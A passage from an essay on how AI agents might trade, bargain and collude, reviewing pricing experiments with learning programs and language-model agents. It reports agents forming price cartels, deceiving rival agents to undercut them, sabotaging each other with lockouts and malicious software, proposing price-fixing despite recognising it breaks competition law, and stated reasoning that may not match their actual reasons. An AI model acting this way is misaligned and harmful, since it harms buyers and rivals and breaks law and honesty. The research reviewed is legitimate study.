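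More patient bargainers tend to get better deals. In a standard model where two sides take turns making offers, a side that goes first and has a discount factor of 0.9 (a higher factor means more patience) gets about 71% of the gains from trade when the other side's factor is 0.8. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models bargained much as this model predicts. They add that people who can choose their agents' goals may choose ones that make the agents stubborn, and that if everybody does so, deals that would have helped both sides may fail. AI systems that build their own negotiators would have the same incentive, as in a commitment race, where each side tries to commit to its demands before the other does.

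Fast buyers can also make a market unstable, especially if they all run the same program. Suppose two data centres can each handle 600 jobs an hour, and 1,000 buyers have one job each. If one centre charges 1.00 and the other 1.01, all 1,000 buyers may choose the cheaper one, which can't serve them all, while the other stands idle. The busy centre then raises its price, the idle one cuts its price, and all the buyers switch. Buyers could avoid this by reacting less predictably. If they started evenly split and each had only a 10% chance of switching in any minute, about 50 of the 500 at the more expensive centre would move in the first minute, and the sellers would have time to adjust.

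Identical buyers also make the same mistakes. If 100 independent systems each misjudge how many chips they need by about 10%, most of their errors cancel out, and total demand is wrong by only about 1%. If the systems are copies that use the same faulty forecast, total demand is wrong by 10%, which distorts the price of chips for everyone who relies on it. Hadfield and Koh think that copying the same agent within and between firms could cause this kind of error. They add that automated traders couldn't absorb the wave of selling in the 2010 flash crash because they could take on only limited risk. A market of AI systems would be safer if some of them ran different software and held enough stock to sell when others couldn't.

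### Beating a rival without cutting prices

Since Bertrand competition leaves sellers with so little profit, they have good reason to compete in other ways, such as on quality. But a seller gains nothing from making good chips if buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose A's chips cost 1.00 each to make and work 95% of the time, while B's cost 0.60 and work half the time. If buyers look only at the price, B wins. If both sellers guarantee to replace every faulty chip, supplying a working chip costs A about 1.05 and B 1.20, so A can charge less than B. This works only if sellers have to honour their guarantees.

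Speed may be cheaper to offer than quality. Hanson estimates that running an emulation twice as fast would take hardware that costs twice as much, but for only half as long, so a job would cost the same. If this also holds for AI systems, sellers of purely mental work should all be very fast. They would differ in speed mainly in physical work, where a crane or a chemical reaction limits the pace.

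A seller can also raise its rival's costs. In the example where chips cost A 0.90 and B 1.00, A makes at most 0.10 per chip. Suppose A signs an exclusive contract with the only cheap supplier of pure silicon, which raises B's cost to 1.50. If buyers are willing to pay that much, A can charge almost 1.50 and make almost 0.60 per chip, so it can afford to pay the supplier up to 0.50 per chip for refusing to sell to B. This hurts buyers as well as B, although nobody has broken a contract or taken anyone's property.

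Sabotage has the same effect on B's costs. A might poison the data that B trains on, or send B thousands of fake orders. Property rights would have to protect against sabotage as well as theft. As with deposits, the penalty would have to be large, because it is much harder to prove who sent a fake order than who is holding a stolen chip.

Finally, a seller can make it hard for buyers to leave. Hadfield and Koh observe that some agents may work best with others of the same type, so a buyer's choice will depend on what other buyers have chosen. If most factories use A's control software, a new factory may choose it even if B's is better and cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to refuse to deal with outside agents, which would protect a seller in a similar way.

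### Money without a state

All these prices are in units of energy, but energy would be awkward to use as money. Large amounts of electricity are hard to store, and a system far from the dam may not be able to receive it. Chips are easier to move, but they wear out and newer designs replace them. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a system that saves 100 of them will have the equivalent of 70 a year later.

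A could instead issue notes, each promising 1 megawatt-hour on demand. B could spend them at a copper mine that has no use for A's electricity, if the mine expected others to accept them too. But A might issue too many. If A can generate 1,000 megawatt-hours a month and 5,000 notes are in circulation, it can't honour them all at once, and fast, similar AI systems might all try to redeem them within the same second. A's fear of losing future business would restrain it, as it does in repeated trade. Notes backed by several dams would be safer than notes backed by one.

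AI systems may need very little money if they keep good enough records. Suppose A owes B 10 units, B owes C 10, and C owes A 8. A single payment of 2 units from A to C settles all 28 units of debt. Banks already cancel debts against each other this way, and AI systems could do it continuously for thousands of traders. But everyone has to trust the records, and a trader with a large debt may abandon its name and come back under a new one.

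Bitcoin avoids some of these problems, because no single party issues it or keeps its records. Its rules limit the supply, and a seller doesn't need to trust the buyer's promise to pay later. But running it uses a lot of electricity, which A and B would rather use for other things, and nothing guarantees that anyone will accept it tomorrow.

A protector could make the value of its own money more reliable by accepting only that money for its fees. Every system that wanted protection would then need some of the money, much as people need their country's currency to pay taxes. The protector could also pay its own debts by issuing more.

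## Whether AI sellers would collude

Under Bertrand competition, A and B undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Both can foresee this, so they could agree on a higher price instead. They might not even need to talk, if each expects that a price cut today would lead to low prices tomorrow. When sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

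### How a high price can last

Suppose that two sellers, A and B, make chips at a cost of 1 unit of energy each, and that each could supply the whole market of 100 buyers, who will each pay up to 3 units for one chip every period. If both charge 3, each sells 50 chips and makes a profit of 100 per period. If A charges 2.99 instead, it sells to every buyer and makes 199 that period, but B responds by cutting its price, and from the next period on both sell at cost and make no profit. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the price at 3 is worth 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200, to A, which is slightly more than the 199 it would make by undercutting B.

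In general, n identical sellers each get 1/n of the monopoly profit, and one that undercuts the others gets nearly all of it once. If δ is the discount factor, holding the price pays when

(1/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

Patient sellers won't necessarily end up charging 3. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, because no seller gains by being the only one to raise its price, and the same threat can support any price in between. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory establishes which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one sellers will reach.

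Fast repricing makes collusion easier. Suppose a seller's discount factor over a year is 0.5. If sellers can change prices only once a year, at most two of them can hold a high price. With monthly changes, the discount factor between price changes rises to about 0.94, which lets up to 17 sellers hold it. With daily changes, more than 500 could. An AI seller might respond to a rival's price cut within seconds, which would leave the rival almost no time to profit from the cut.

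Sellers that can't talk also have to settle on the same price, which should be easier if they think alike. In an experiment in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), every seller running on Google's Gemini opened at exactly 3.00, and every seller running on Claude opened at exactly 2.50. But similar sellers can also abandon a high price together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards.

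New sellers make collusion harder. If eight join A and B, each seller's share of the profit falls from 100 to 20, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Secret discounts also make it harder, because A could keep advertising a price of 3 while charging some buyers less. If B needs an extra period to notice, the threshold for two sellers rises to about 0.71. B may also mistake an ordinary fall in demand for cheating and start a price war.

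### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The current debate began with programs much simpler than language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied two sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns to estimate how much each action will earn in the long run. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. By Lee's account, they settled on prices above the competitive level, and when one seller cut its price, the other punished it before both went back to the high price.

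The punishment matters because high prices alone don't prove collusion. If A's chips suit some buyers better than B's, A can charge more than marginal cost even if neither seller thinks about the future. A program may also keep its price high because it never learned that a lower price would raise its profits. To tell these cases apart from collusion, researchers have to see how the other sellers respond when one cuts its price.

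Later researchers questioned how much the Q-learning result depends on the programs' design. Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that programs can reach seemingly collusive prices because they experiment too little. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from what it would have earned at prices it didn't charge.

Bichler and colleagues paired seven other learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. One of them, UCB, picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit. After 10 million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB. But when two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed near the maximum, even though UCB learns only from its own profits, not from its rival's prices. This may be because the copies try the same prices at the same time, so neither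 learns how much it could gain by undercutting the other.

Prices could also take a long time to become competitive. In pairings where neither method used its rival's prices, this took a median of about 600,000 periods, or 68 years at one price an hour.

Language models reach collusive prices much faster than simpler pricing algorithms do. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in a market with two sellers for 300 periods. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and let them write short notes to themselves. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and they often mentioned the danger of a price war in their notes.

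There are three main objections to this experiment. The wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. The agents' notes may not give the real reasons for their choices, since other research has found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what produced its answer. Both sellers also ran on the same model and used it in the same way.

Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high, even for identical products, when they read the full record of recent prices and set one price each period. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose how likely they were to charge each possible price. A program then drew the actual prices at random using those probabilities. When these agents competed against each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

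In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied several other conditions, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
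| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The theory predicts most of these results. Collusion weakened when one seller was impatient or couldn't easily see its rival's prices, and it disappeared with five sellers. The increase with three sellers is harder to explain. The two models of different sizes still colluded because the larger one led and the smaller one followed, so differences between sellers don't always keep prices down.

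### Four models in one market

Lee tested differences between models more thoroughly. Each market had four sellers, each running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek model. These were the cheapest models their makers offered, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee prompted each seller to maximise its long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting or coordination. The sellers couldn't talk to each other, but they saw everyone's prices for the last 20 periods. Lee tested 11 mixes of models, running each mix 20 times for 200 periods per run.

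A unit cost 1 to make. The products differed slightly, so sellers that ignored the future would charge about 1.33, while a cartel would charge 2.05. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller would make 0.20 a period at the cartel price, and could make about 0.36 for one period by undercutting the others. The threshold discount factor is about 0.56, lower than the 0.75 for four sellers of identical products, because a price cut doesn't win every buyer.

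In the table, 0% is the profit of sellers that ignore the future and 100% is the profit of a cartel. A run counts as settled if sellers had almost stopped changing their prices by the end.

| Models in the market | Profit | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
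| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT-only markets had the highest prices but the lowest profits. In most runs, prices drifted so far above the cartel price that many buyers stopped buying. In four of the Gemini-only runs, similar reasoning helped the sellers agree on a price that was also too high. They all opened at 3.00 and stayed there, describing this in their notes as stable cooperation, though they made less than half of what they would have made by competing.

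Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Profits averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than the two models' separate results would suggest, while those with Claude but not Gemini tended to be less collusive. But on Lee's main test, none of the seven mixes differed significantly from the single-model markets after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

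Gemini usually led prices, opening highest and stopping its cuts at a higher level than the others, but it didn't benefit most. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek 87% on the profit scale and Gemini only 59%. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, but Claude was actually slightly ahead of DeepSeek there.

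Lee's evidence of punishment is weak. In the first 30 periods, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek each responded to a new undercut with a price cut more than half the time. After that, Gemini did so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Prices in their markets apparently stayed high because sellers had mostly stopped responding to undercuts, not because the threat of retaliation deterred them from undercutting. The sellers may have learned from the early cuts that undercutting is unprofitable, but Lee didn't test this by forcing one of them to cut its price later.

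Buyers pay the same high price either way, but the price is easier to undercut if it lasts only because sellers have stopped reacting to each other. A system that noticed this could charge a few cents less and keep the extra sales, as DeepSeek did. If A and B are much more capable than these models, they would probably notice, and could then keep the price high only if each expected the other to respond to a price cut.

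### Agents that agree on prices openly

In a simulated competition by the testing company Andon Labs, each AI agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a year. The agents can email and pay each other, so they can form a cartel by explicit agreement. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in early 2026, and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Its rivals were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, according to Inc.

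Newer models have not consistently colluded less than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to start price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

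These cartels often broke down. Reece (2026) cites TechCrunch's account of a round in July in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. For every three bottles sold, Sol would make 65 cents if the three sellers split sales equally at $2.15, and $1.92 if it won all the sales at $2.14.

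TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Breaking truces didn't clearly lead to higher earnings. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

The competition gives agents more reason to cheat than A and B would have. It lasts for a fixed time, so nobody can punish a price cut on the last day. An agent that wants to beat its rivals also gains when they lose money, which makes a truce less valuable to it than to a seller that cares only about its own profit.

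Anthropic reports more stable collusion in a pricing game with three to eight agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every means of direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. But sellers in perfect competition would also match prices, since all would charge marginal cost. Anthropic doesn't give the price levels, the number of runs or the models, so the matching on its own is weak evidence of tacit collusion.

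Agents also sabotaged each other in another experiment in the same report. Three copies of a model had to rewrite one program in three different programming languages, and at first none of them knew about the others. They locked each other out of their accounts and wrote malicious software to stop each other's work. They weren't selling anything or setting prices, so the experiment is better evidence about fights over something that can't be divided than about cartels.

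### Rules and instructions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether rules can stop collusion in a market where two sellers choose how much of two products to make. In an earlier version of this market, by Lin and colleagues (2024), each seller tended to give up the product that its rival could make more cheaply. This left each product with less competition, though an outsider might mistake it for healthy specialisation by comparative advantage.

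Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 trials under each of three sets of rules. According to Lee's summary, telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside mechanism that enforced the rules did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so a ban in the prompt may work in some settings, though it might still fail when there is money to be made. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, and later proposed similar arrangements anyway.

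All these experiments asked agents to make money, so they don't show what agents would do without that instruction. The pressure to profit was especially strong in the vending-machine competition. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety testing, describes a prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. That threat might lead an agent to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

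But a profit goal isn't enough to produce collusion. Lee gave all four models the same instruction, and their profits ranged from near-monopoly levels to less than they would have made by competing. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents also had a profit goal, but they charged competitive prices. How far ahead the agents looked seems to have mattered more.

Nobody would tell A to maximise profit, but it might do so anyway, because getting more energy for each chip would help it prove more theorems. It could also be far more patient than a company. But A would gain little from keeping prices high if it needed only a fixed amount of energy and already had it.

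### A cartel with no authority over it

Human cartels usually have to hide, and their members can't sue each other for cheating. With no competition authority, A and B could write their agreement down and enforce it. For example, each could place 100 units of energy in escrow and lose them if it undercut the other. Undercutting gains a seller about 100, so the agreement would hold even if neither cared about the future. Each could also submit a program that charges 3 only if the other's program does the same.

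Buyers would have some ways to undermine collusion, such as placing larger orders less often. If A and B have a discount factor of 0.9 and buyers order chips every period, the two can easily keep the price high. But if all the buyers order ten periods' worth of chips at once, each seller values profit from the next order only 0.35 times as much as profit from the current one. Each would then do better by undercutting its rival to win the current order.

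The buyers could also promise all their future business to the first seller that charges 2.10. That seller would make 110 a period instead of 100, so it would gain by accepting, however patient it is. With four sellers making 50 each, a price of 1.51 would be enough to attract one. The buyers would have to keep their promise even when the other seller offered 2.09, and some would be tempted to break it. Copies with a single shared goal could commit more easily than 100 separate buyers, because no copy would gain by breaking the promise. Buyers could also build their own factory, if they could get the materials and learn how to make chips.

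A new or excluded seller, C, would have good reason to help the buyers, since it could charge 2.90 and win them all. If A and B let C into the cartel, each would get about 67 units a period instead of 100, so they might prefer to keep it out by force. If guarding against C took 60 units a period, they would have 140 left, or 70 each, slightly more than if they let C join. If it took more than about 67, they would do better to admit C. A cartel would therefore be much harder to break if it held an easily defended mine or power plant that every chipmaker needs.

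A cartel that can do all this already has much of what a government needs. It sets rules, watches for violations, punishes members and keeps rivals out of its territory. For buyers who can't get chips elsewhere, its mark-up of 2 units is much like a tax. The cartel would also have a reason to protect its buyers from thieves, because a system whose energy has been stolen can't buy chips. The English East India Company is a rough human precedent. It began as a trading company with a monopoly in 1600 and was collecting taxes in Bengal by 1765.

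But a chip cartel would have narrower interests than Olson's stationary bandit, who takes a share of everything his subjects produce. The cartel gains from its buyers' prosperity only if they spend more on chips. It might let one buyer rob another if the robber would buy as many chips with the money as the victim would have.

Its members could also quarrel over how to divide the profits, especially if they used different resources or some had to do most of the guarding. In Lee's markets, the seller that led prices up earned less than those that followed, so a leader might demand compensation. A and B could settle such disputes by giving one body control over prices, guards and profits, which would bring them close to merging.
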